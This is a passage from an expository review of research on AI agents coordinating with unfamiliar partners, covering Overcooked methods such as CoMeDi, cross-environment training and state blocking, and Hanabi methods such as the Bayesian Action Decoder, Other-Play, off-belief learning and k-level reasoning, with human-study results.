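This is a good reply to the claim that the agent succeeds without modelling anyone, but it only describes what an optimal agent would do. A policy can also cooperate with everyone by choosing actions that are safe with any partner. An agent that always chose the safe third action in Forkel and colleagues' game would score the same with every partner and learn nothing about any of them. Keeping out of narrow passages in Overcooked may work similarly. To find out whether an agent tells its partners apart, researchers have to check whether it acts differently with different partners in the same situation.

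Even an agent that passes this test may have a very limited model of its partners. It can distinguish people only by differences that mattered among its training partners, such as speed or direction of travel, and it doesn't need to represent what they believe or want. The claim made for methods that explicitly infer a partner's intentions is stronger.

### Searching for conventions that clash

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety of conventions to chance. Several of the 32 runs may settle on the same convention, and a rare one may never appear. Some researchers have therefore rewarded partners for choosing different actions, but this can produce differences that don't matter. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot act differently at many steps and still work well together.

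Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead count two conventions as different if players from one score badly with players from the other. Their method, CoMeDi, creates conventions one at a time. Each new pair of players tries to maximise

J(new, new) − α × J(new, old)

where "old" is the earlier convention with which the new one works best, and α sets how much the clash counts. If the first pair of robots swerves right and α is 1, a second pair that also swerves right gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a pair that swerves left gets 1 − 0 = 1. The second pair will therefore learn to swerve left.

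In a longer game, players can exploit this formula by learning a secret handshake. One cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place. If the other picks it up, they cook normally. If not, the first cook treats its partner as an outsider and spoils the game. The pair then scores well together and badly with everyone else, although its way of cooking may not be new. Such a partner is useless for practice because people don't behave like this.

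CoMeDi discourages handshakes with a method Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. The program plays the start of a training game with moves drawn partly from the new convention and partly from an encounter with the old one. At a random moment, a pair using the new convention takes over and earns the ordinary score from there on. An untouched plate is then no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded, because the players may have to finish the game together from that position.

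Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game in which two players move along a line of five positions, score by landing on the same one, and lose heavily if either steps off. Without mixed-play, a player deliberately stepped off in 16% of games that paired a player using the new convention with one using the first. With a moderate amount of mixed-play, this never happened, and two players using the new convention got a perfect score together. Doubling that amount lost some of the variety, because the new players followed the first convention exactly in 24% of games.

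For Overcooked, the researchers generated eight conventions and trained one agent, CoMeDi, partly by self-play and partly by imitating all eight. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged a score of 3.68 with CoMeDi. They averaged 2.48 with an agent trained without mixed-play, 2.24 with one whose practice partners had been rewarded for taking different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. With an expert human partner they averaged 3.25, slightly but significantly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045). The study didn't test Fictitious Co-Play, so it doesn't show that deliberately searching for conventions is better than relying on 32 random seeds.

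Sarkar and colleagues also looked at which of the eight conventions people followed. Of 5,000 moments in games with participants, 2,349 clearly matched one of them. Half of these matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and three conventions never appeared. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention most often, three the eighth and two the third, but nobody kept to a single one throughout. People therefore varied less than the simulated partners, and the agent's advantage probably came from coping when people departed from their usual pattern.

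Implicit modelling of a partner in Overcooked doesn't always require a long memory. The agent chose each move from what it could see at that moment and had no record of earlier play, so it must have told one convention from another by cues visible in the kitchen, such as where its partner was standing or which way they faced.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Agents that train with varied partners in one kitchen may not play well in a different one. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent plays only with a copy of itself, in a different kitchen each game. It maximises the average of Jₘ(A, A) over many kitchens m, where Jₘ is the score in kitchen m. They call this Cross-Environment Cooperation.

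Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why training in many kitchens helps an agent cooperate with new partners. Two players begin on opposite sides of a grid and must each reach a different green square. In a fixed grid, self-play settles on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner whose training run settled on the opposite rule. Fictitious Co-Play can learn a better rule, such as going up if the partner goes down, but this also fails when the squares move. If the squares move in every training game, the players can't rely on fixed directions and have to learn a rule about the task itself. With new partners in a grid it had never seen, the agent trained this way scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a player that always responds perfectly.

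For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving areas around them, makes sure cooking is still possible, and rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training to use them as tests. In cross-play on those five, the new agents scored higher on average than agents trained in the kitchen being tested.

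Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens. They had learned sequences such as moving to the third square from the left and pressing "interact". But each of these agents had trained in only one kitchen. Strouse and colleagues had originally trained a single agent for all five kitchens, with a view centred on itself, so that agent might have done a little better.

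Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent had seen neither kitchen but scored higher with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained there (p < .001). An agent trained with E3T scored highest in the study. E3T trains an agent in self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and also trains a network to predict the partner's next action. The agent therefore had an explicit model of its partner's actions, learned without human data.

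Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent as the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often. A version with extra practice in the test kitchen received significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to people will also follow them into inefficient plans, which would explain why participants liked it more but scored lower with it. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

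The advantage in cross-play has also proved hard to repeat. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained both kinds of agent again, along with a method of their own, and reported these average cross-play scores:

| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
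| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Here Fictitious Co-Play did far better than Cross-Environment Cooperation in two kitchens and about as well in the other two. The cross-environment agents were at a disadvantage because they had never seen these kitchens, but the same was true when Jha and colleagues found them ahead. Which method does better, and by how much, seems to depend on how each group builds and trains its agents. The case for training in varied kitchens is strongest when the agent will have to work in places it hasn't seen.

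### Varying both at once

Self-play across many kitchens weakens conventions but doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and compared them in identical situations. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In Counter Circuit, when carrying an onion below the right-hand pot, some agents moved left and others went for the pot.

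Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses these disagreements for training. Six agents first learn by self-play across generated kitchens, and the program saves an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each. A new agent then practises with these frozen partners in constantly changing kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had also tried to combine the two kinds of variety, but without getting good results from a standard network.

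Zhang and colleagues added a prediction exercise. At every step, the network has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its own next move. Training then maximises

average score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the importance of the exercise. The next state of the kitchen depends partly on the partner's move. To predict it well, the network's memory has to hold information about how the partner behaves, even though nobody labels the partners or tells the network which differences to look for.

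To test the new agent, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, which included agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

It is unknown how much the prediction exercise contributed to the agents' gain with people. Removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores between agents, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that version with people, so the gain could have come entirely from the two kinds of variety.

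Variety among the partners did not explain the ranking either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and the new method's 0.30. The new method's agent did best with people even though its training partners were the least varied of the four populations measured, but it had trained with them in far more kitchens.

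The same study contains the most direct evidence on whether such agents form an estimate of their partner. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal state whether the current partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. It did better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on, as expected if the agent were gathering evidence. The same test on a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent showed no such pattern. That agent had neither practised with partners of different skill nor done the prediction exercise, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two produced the estimate.

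A network can encode information that doesn't affect its actions, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the agent's actions in the same situation with partners of different skill. The actions differed more than expected by chance for every agent in all five standard kitchens. In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, one pot contains two onions, and a nearer pot contains one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, because the partner will probably bring the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot, which ensures that at least one soup gets cooked.

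This is close to what one would expect if the agent models its partners implicitly, and it can't be explained by harmless habits that suit every partner. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the internal estimate to see whether the agent's actions changed too. The evidence from human partners is weaker. The agent predicted participants' movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill loosely matched how much Overcooked they said they had played. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network captures broad skill but not what a particular partner is about to do.

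### Blocked squares and team steering

State blocking, the method Kang and colleagues added to the comparison above, creates varied partners by penalising them during training for coming close to a chosen state, such as standing in a certain spot, so that they have to find another way to make the soup. The final agent trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. It earns only the ordinary score and isn't told which states its partners are avoiding. The method resembles Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which gave partners hidden rewards and penalties for particular events, but nobody has to list the events in advance.

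Blocking the only plate dispenser would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates how much blocking a state lowers the team's expected score. As training goes on, it picks the most damaging states less and less often.

State blocking's advantage over Fictitious Co-Play is largest when many conventions are equally good. Kang and colleagues built a game in which four agents must each reach a different one of four squares, which they can do in 24 ways. Both methods scored over 980 in self-play. When paired with agents from other training runs, Fictitious Co-Play fell to 236, while state blocking still scored 957.

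Like E3T, state blocking trains a network to predict the partner's next action. In Counter Circuit, removing only this prediction lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 142. Removing only the blocked partners lowered it to 38, so the choice of practice partners mattered much more than explicit prediction.

In a study with 40 people, the method had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivered soup. Some of the lead may be due to tuning, because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each game and mostly ran the other methods with published settings.

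Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, doubt that variety is enough, however researchers produce it. No population of training partners can cover everything people do, and an agent that has learned to work with every partner may become a generalist that never helps the team play better. Their agent tries to recognise the team's current strategy and move the team towards a more productive strategy.

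They first train a pool of teams, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network then learns to look at recent play and estimate which team in the pool it most resembles. Each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, so the estimated quality of the current play is

Q = p(1) × S(1) + p(2) × S(2) + …

where p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m. The agent earns extra reward in training whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has a poor team with quality 0.2 and a good one with quality 0.9. If play first resembles the poor team with probability 0.8 and later the good one with probability 0.8, Q rises from 0.34 to 0.76, and the extra reward is proportional to the difference of 0.42. Unlike the agents that pick up their partner's skill as a by-product of training, this one has a separate component for recognising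 how the team is playing.

Thirty people played with the steering agent, ten of them alone with it and twenty in teams of two people and one agent. Each person or pair also played with two other agents trained for variety. In a kitchen where making soup takes a long chain of handovers, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 with the other two. In a three-player version of Forced Coordination, pairs averaged 479 with the steering agent, compared with 435 and 423. These differences were statistically significant, but the steering agent didn't significantly beat both rivals in any of the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. With only ten people or ten pairs in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

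## Reasoning about what a partner believes in Hanabi

In Overcooked, an agent mostly needs to predict what its partner will do. In Hanabi, players depend on their partner to learn about their own cards, so an agent also has to judge what its partner meant by a hint and how its partner will understand the hints it gives.

### How a hint carries more than its literal content

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of information in a hint. The first is the literal fact, such as that a card is red, which would be true even if the partner had picked the hint at random. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this grounded information. The second is what a player can infer from the partner's choice of this hint over every other possible move.

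Suppose that at the start of a game, a player learns that one of their cards is red. Only 1s are playable at this point. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if the player ignores the cards they can see, the chance that theirs is playable is 3/10. Now suppose the partner gives this hint with probability 0.6 when the card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(playable | hint) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

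A partner with the opposite convention mostly names a colour as a warning not to play the card. The two probabilities then change places, and the answer is 0.03 / 0.45, or about 0.07. If the partner hints at random, the hint is equally likely in both cases and the chance stays at 0.3. The same hint about the same card can therefore mean "play it", "don't play it" or nothing beyond the colour, depending on the partner's policy. (The player can also take for granted that the partner means to help, because they share a score.)

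Players can also learn from the hints a partner doesn't give. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams et al., 2017) describes a player who holds a red 1 and a blue 1 when another red 1 is already on the table. The partner could point out both 1s but names the blue card instead. The player can infer that the blue card is playable and that they probably hold a 1 that isn't, since otherwise "1" would have been the natural hint.

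Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues describe. Alice tells Carol that one of Carol's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet because nobody has played the red 1. But the white 2 would be playable, so Carol will probably assume she has that card and play it by mistake. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, can see the red 2 and wonders why Alice would mislead Carol. The only sensible explanation is that Bob holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that Alice expects him to play it before Carol's turn. Alice then gets two cards played with one information token. To understand the move, Bob has to recognise that Carol will believe something false and that Alice has foreseen it.

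### Writing the partner's habits by hand

A program that draws such inferences needs some assumption about how its partner hints. In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba based theirs on the philosopher H. P. Grice's argument that people expect what others tell them to be relevant and unambiguous. In Hanabi, a hint should therefore be about a card that the player receiving it can use now, and that player should act on the cards it points out.

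The agent keeps a table for every card in both hands. Each table lists the 25 possible combinations of colour and number, with how many copies of each the card could still be. When the partner learns that one of their cards is red, the agent sets the other four colours in that card's table to zero. The agent can already see this card, so it uses the table to track what the partner knows about it.

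To choose a hint, the agent first decides what it wants the partner to do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if necessary. It then predicts the partner's response to each possible hint. It assumes the partner will play a hinted card if, as far as they know, it could be playable. Otherwise, they will discard it if it could be one the team can spare. The agent rejects any hint that would lead to a wrong play or to the loss of a card it wants played or kept. It gives each remaining hint three points for each correct play, two for each useless card discarded and one for each spare card discarded.

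For example, suppose the partner's opening hand has a red 1, a red 4 and no other red cards or 1s. Naming red might lead the partner to play the 4, so the agent rejects that hint. Pointing out the 1 leads only to a correct play, so that hint earns three points.

Eger and colleagues built two versions. The "intentional" agent gives hints in this way but plays a card only when it is certain the card is playable. The "full" agent also applies the prediction rule to hints it receives, doing what it would expect a partner to do in its place. They ran 10,000 simulated games for each pairing of these agents and a baseline, an older program that plays only cards it is sure of and sometimes gives random hints.

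Reasoning about intentions helped only when the partner hinted as the agent assumed. Two full agents averaged 17.1 points, compared with 12.8 for two baseline agents. But a full agent paired with a baseline agent averaged only 6.9, largely because it interpreted random hints as intentional. Two intentional agents averaged 12.6, slightly less than the baseline pair, because each gave hints that required an inference neither agent made.

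Walton-Rivers and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their agent a copy of its partner's program. The agent searches through possible continuations of the game and uses the copy to predict each of its partner's moves, so it doesn't need to model the reasons for them. Over games with two to five players and seven kinds of teammate, this raised the average score from 5.9 to 10.74. The copy was especially useful with a deliberately flawed teammate that took risks unless others gave it enough information. The agent averaged 4.82 with that teammate, while the next best agent averaged 3.26. Walton-Rivers and colleagues list as a limitation that an agent wouldn't have such a copy when playing with a stranger.

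### A belief that all players share

Reasoning about beliefs can go on forever, because Alice has a belief about the cards, Bob has one about Alice's belief, and so on. Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder avoids this with a public belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards based only on what every player has seen. All players calculate the same public belief, so none has to guess what the others calculated.

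A player who relied on the public belief alone would make no use of their view of the partner's hand. The method therefore imagines a coordinator who sees only public information. Before each turn, the coordinator announces a plan that assigns a move to every hand the player might be looking at. One plan might be "if your partner's newest card is playable, hint red; otherwise, discard your oldest card". The player looks at the partner's hand and makes the corresponding move. Everyone knows the plan, so they can rule out every hand for which it prescribed a different move:

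new belief in hand f ∝ old belief in hand f × (1 if the plan gives the observed move for f, otherwise 0)

The calculation is the same as at the start of this section, with 1 and 0 in place of 0.6 and 0.1. If the plan calls for the hint only when the card is playable, the chance that it is playable rises from 0.3 to 1.

The players have no coordinator during a game, so each runs the same network with the same random numbers, shared beforehand, and arrives at the same plan. An exact calculation would be far too slow because a two-player game can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands. The program instead keeps a separate estimate for each card and updates it from a sample of hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

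Agents trained this way averaged 24.17 points in two-player self-play and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. The best comparison agent averaged 23.92 points, with 47.5% perfect games. It received only the beliefs that follow from literal hints and card counts, and had to learn what its partner's moves meant through its network's memory. Explicit belief tracking therefore improved the score, but a network with memory learned most of what it needed without such tracking.

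Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the agents conveyed about their cards came from conventions rather than from literal hints and card counting. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner played its newest card next in over 80% of cases, so these two hints had become a signal to play that card. A newcomer who took "red" to be mainly about the red cards would not know to do this.

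### Why an accurate belief can be wrong about a stranger

A belief about hidden cards depends on the policy that produced the moves so far. If h is what a player has observed, s is a possible state of the game, including the hidden cards, and π is the policy that the other players follow, the belief is

B(s | h) = P(s | h, π)

In self-play, the agent has the right π because its partner is a copy of itself. Suppose its copies use the convention with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. When the agent calculates a 0.72 chance that a card is playable, about 72% of such cards will be playable. With a partner who uses the opposite convention, it will still calculate 0.72, but only about 7% of the cards will be playable. If it plays three of them, there is roughly an 80% chance that all three plays fail, which ends the game. A larger network or a bigger sample of hands would only bring the agent's estimate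 closer to 0.72, which is the correct probability when the partner is a copy of itself.

The Bayesian Action Decoder is even more vulnerable to this error, because its update eliminates hands instead of making them less likely. A stranger's move could lead the agent to rule out the hand it is holding. To keep the calculation stable, Foerster and colleagues mix in the belief based on literal hints at a weight of 1%, which also leaves the true hand with a small probability.

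In the Other-Play study, one model averaged 23.99 points in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues had picked this model for its cross-play score, so the three-point gap is on the small side. The gap was more than 21 points among the study's twelve agents described earlier, which also differed in network design.

If the trouble comes from assuming the wrong partner policy, an agent should do better with strangers who play like its training partner. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this with 30 self-play agents, ten from each of three training methods. For all 900 pairings, they measured how often the test partner chose the move that the agent's training partner would have chosen. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with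 correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

The pairings include each agent with itself, which probably strengthens the correlation a little. Bad play may both result from disagreement and cause it, because it leads to unusual positions where even similar agents may disagree. Still, one would expect this pattern if agents respond to every partner as though it were the one they trained with.

### Other-Play: removing codes based on arbitrary labels

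Other-Play does nothing to correct the agent's beliefs about a particular stranger. It changes the training so that fewer private codes are worth learning. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) for a pair of policies, Other-Play maximises

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible relabellings. In every training game, each player sees the cards through its own random recolouring.

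Suppose an agent training with Other-Play begins to use "blue" to mean "play your first card". Its partner will see that hint as blue only one time in five, so the code usually fails and the agent gains nothing by keeping it. Codes based on numbers can survive because a 1 must be played before a 2, so the numbers are not interchangeable. Other-Play agents do tend to point out playable cards by number.

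Hu and colleagues prove that if the designer of one agent uses Other-Play, the designer of its partner can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the players share no names for the things they could relabel, so it doesn't cover human partners.

Other-Play raised the average cross-play score among the twelve agents with varied network designs from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 with the side task described earlier. Self-play scores hardly changed. The agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed a wider range of strategies and coordinated less well.

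One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring can't remove this code because it works equally well however the colours are relabelled. The designer also has to tell the program which labels are interchangeable, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but may be hard in a less regular game.

Yu and colleagues got the opposite result when they added Other-Play to three training methods, using agents that differed only in their random seed. The average cross-play score fell for all three methods. For the base method that Hu and colleagues had also used, it fell from 14.12 to 11.35. With ten agents per method, each drop is close to what chance could produce, but all three were in the same direction, and the agents also did worse with partners trained by other methods. Without Other-Play, the base method had scored only 2.52 in Hu and colleagues' study.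 It probably scored higher in Yu and colleagues' study in part because their agents all had the same network design. Other-Play may help most when the agents would otherwise differ a great deal.

Yu and colleagues had more success with a cruder change, replacing 20% of the partner's moves with random legal ones late in training. This raised the cross-play scores of all three methods, though the strongest method's score rose only from 14.12 to 14.70. When a partner's moves are sometimes random, an agent gains less from reading a precise meaning into them.

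### Off-belief learning: interpreting the past through a fixed policy

Self-play agents form codes because the meaning of a hint and the response to it develop together. One agent hints blue because its partner will play the first card, and the partner plays the first card because that is what blue has come to mean. Off-belief learning prevents this by fixing in advance how agents interpret past moves. The agent learns a policy π₁ that is best assuming that all moves so far came from a fixed policy π₀ and all future moves will come from π₁.

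Let B₀(s | h) be the probability of state s given the history h, on the assumption that everyone has followed π₀. The value of an action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ B₀(s | h) × [ r(s, a) + V₁(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible states s. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and V₁(s′) is the expected future score from the next state s′ if everyone follows π₁ from then on. The agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T). When T is small, it nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

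At the first level, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player is equally likely to give the red hint whether or not the card is playable, so the chance that it is playable stays at 0.3 and the agent learns only that the card is red. But the agent expects its partner's future moves to make good use of any facts it passes on, so giving informative hints is still worthwhile.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn on a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can take 0.5 instead of guessing. Self-play agents use the light as a code. They score 10 with partners that use the same code and lose 10 with the roughly half of trained agents that use a different one.

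In off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's move as random, so he learns nothing from the light. A guess would be worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice can foresee this, so the light is worth 0.5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 even if Alice and Bob come from different training runs.

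Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and any T above zero, there is only one possible π₁. This is because the beliefs no longer depend on what the agent is learning, so one can use these fixed beliefs to work out the value of each move, from the last in the game back to the first. Independent training runs should therefore agree, apart from errors in training.

The proof requires players to take turns. If two robots must swerve at the same moment, there are no past moves to interpret, and off-belief learning is no better than self-play at choosing a side. A designer can give such a game turns by having one player choose first in secret, but the order of the players may affect the result.

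Hanabi is too large to solve by working backwards from the end of the game, so Hu and colleagues first train a network to predict a player's own hand from games between random players. At each turn of the main training, the program draws a hand from this network's predictions and simulates the agent's move and its partner's reply as if that hand were the real one. The agent learns from the simulated results. Giving an ordinary agent these grounded beliefs as extra information wouldn't work, because it could ignore them and still develop a code.

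The first-level agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so literal information and good planning are enough for almost 21 of the 25 possible points. The agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. In most other cases they knew only the number, and Hu and colleagues found on inspection that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

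Researchers can then put conventions back in a controlled way by using the first-level policy as the new π₀. If first-level agents give the red hint with probability 0.6 for a playable card and 0.1 otherwise, a second-level agent that receives the hint calculates a 0.72 probability that the card is playable, and so does a second-level agent from any other run. When its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can also infer that the partner has probably seen a reason against it. After four levels, the agents averaged 24.10 in self-play, about the same as Other-Play (24.14), and 23.76 in cross-play, about two points higher than Other-Play (21.77).

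Further levels didn't help with every partner. Hu and colleagues tested the agents with one partner that hints mainly by colour and another that hints mainly by number. Between the second and fourth levels, the average score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with the colour-hinting partner but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with the number-hinting one.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning is an older idea from behavioural economics. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, and each higher level responds to the one below. Unlike off-belief learning, K-level reasoning makes the same assumption about the partner's past and future moves. A level-1 agent in Hanabi therefore takes hints literally, as a first-level off-belief agent does, but it also expects its partner to keep playing at random and wasting its hints. In the cat-and-dog game, such an agent expects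 no benefit from showing Bob the animal, so it ends the game for 1 point.

When Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi for the Other-Play paper, ten levels of training produced agents that averaged less than 7 points in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results, mainly by training all the levels at the same time. Each level then trains with a version of the level below that is still learning, instead of a finished one as in the usual procedure.

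With the usual procedure, level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all three lives in about 20% of games with these unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with the familiar one. When all levels trained together, level-5 agents averaged 23.47 with the familiar partner and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones, and rarely lost all their lives with either.

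Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's beliefs about the hidden cards. A partner that keeps changing gives the same hint for different reasons at different times, so the agent can infer less from the hint and has to rely more on its literal content. They tested this by training a network to predict hidden cards from a level-1 agent's moves. Its predictions were worse when the moves came from many stages of training than when they all came from the finished agent (an error of 1.70 against 1.58).

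They trained another agent to play well with all the levels, especially the top two. The table compares the methods in two-player Hanabi. Its last column gives scores with a human proxy, a network that Cui and colleagues trained by behaviour cloning on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
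| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with the additional agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Other-Play agents score higher with one another than first-level off-belief agents do, but five points lower with the human proxy. A good cross-play score can rest on conventions that agents trained with the same method share but other players don't. Cui and colleagues report the best result with the human proxy for their k-level reasoning agent, but they use a score of 16.00 for off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for off-belief learning, which would make the two methods about equal. K-level reasoning has a practical advantage because it doesn't require a list of interchangeable labels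 or a way to restart the game from imagined hands.

### Which of these agents model beliefs?

Eger and colleagues' agent comes closest to theory of mind. It tracks what its partner knows separately from what it knows itself, and uses this to predict what the partner will do. The Bayesian Action Decoder also represents beliefs explicitly, but only those that all players can calculate from a plan they share. Walton-Rivers and colleagues' search program has an excellent model of its partner's actions but doesn't model the partner's beliefs.

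Other-Play only prevents certain opaque conventions. An agent trained with it may still learn to infer its own cards from a partner's hints, as any network with a memory can, but nothing in the method makes that inference more accurate when the partner is unfamiliar. K-level agents have no explicit beliefs either. Their assumptions about a partner are implicit in their policies and come from the agents they trained with.

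Off-belief learning is harder to classify. It uses an explicit belief model in training, but that model covers the agent's own hidden cards, and the finished agent plays without it. A first-level agent also makes the deliberately inaccurate assumption that its partner's past moves were random, even when the partner is a copy of itself. The accuracy of this assumption matters less than using the same one in every training run.

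None of these methods explicitly revises its assumption about how the partner hints as the game goes on. Suppose an agent thought the two opposite conventions from the start of this section equally likely. A first hint of red would leave the chance that the card is playable at 0.3, as if the partner hinted at random. If the card then turned out to be playable, the probability of the "play it" convention would rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. A second hint of red, about another card with a 0.3 chance of being playable, would raise that chance to 0.57. The agent would be cautious at first and trust its partner's hints more as evidence accumulated.

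Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other like this within a game and that off-belief learning doesn't capture it. The additional agent that Cui and colleagues trained could adapt implicitly, because it practised with several levels and has a memory of the game so far. They suggest that this helps explain its higher scores.

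## How Hanabi agents perform with human partners

Most of the Hanabi scores so far came from agents playing with each other or with a network that imitates people. Tests with real players are rarer because every game takes someone's time and a reliable average needs many games. The averages also depend on whether researchers give a team that loses all three lives 0 points, as the published rules require, or count the cards on its stacks. Counting the cards penalizes agents much less for taking risks or causing misunderstandings.

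### Early tests with board-game players

Eger and colleagues tested their hand-written agents, which choose hints by predicting how the partner will respond, with people and in simulation. The agents averaged around 15.0 points with people, according to Hu and colleagues. In simulation, two agents that gave such hints but never acted on the implied meaning averaged 12.6. The higher score with people suggests that many of them understood the hints roughly as intended. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists a similar average for another hand-written program based on Grice's ideas. The two projects' experiments included hundreds of people, but Siu and colleagues warn that early Hanabi studies were run under conditions too different for close comparison.

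Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play, which relabels the colours during training, with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without any information about either. Some deals are much harder than others, so the researchers used each shuffled deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

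People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = .004). The self-play agent was a strong baseline that had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training runs, but its ability to work with agents much like itself helped little with people.

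These averages would have been much lower under the published rules, which score a lost game as 0. Other-Play teams survived 55% of their games, so with perfect scores in all of those they would have averaged 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 points at most. Self-play teams survived 15%, for a maximum average of 0.15 × 25 = 3.75. Other-Play would very probably still have scored higher, but its 15.75 can't be compared with averages from studies that follow the published scoring.

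### Similar scores but different opinions

A team can score well even if the person didn't enjoy the game or trust their partner. Siu and colleagues examined both the score and the person's experience by comparing Other-Play with SmartBot, the hand-written program that assumes everyone follows the same rules it does. They expected people to score better with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its training method was designed for unfamiliar partners and SmartBot's rules were not.

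Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. The score was the number of cards on the stacks, with no extra penalty for losing all three lives. Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

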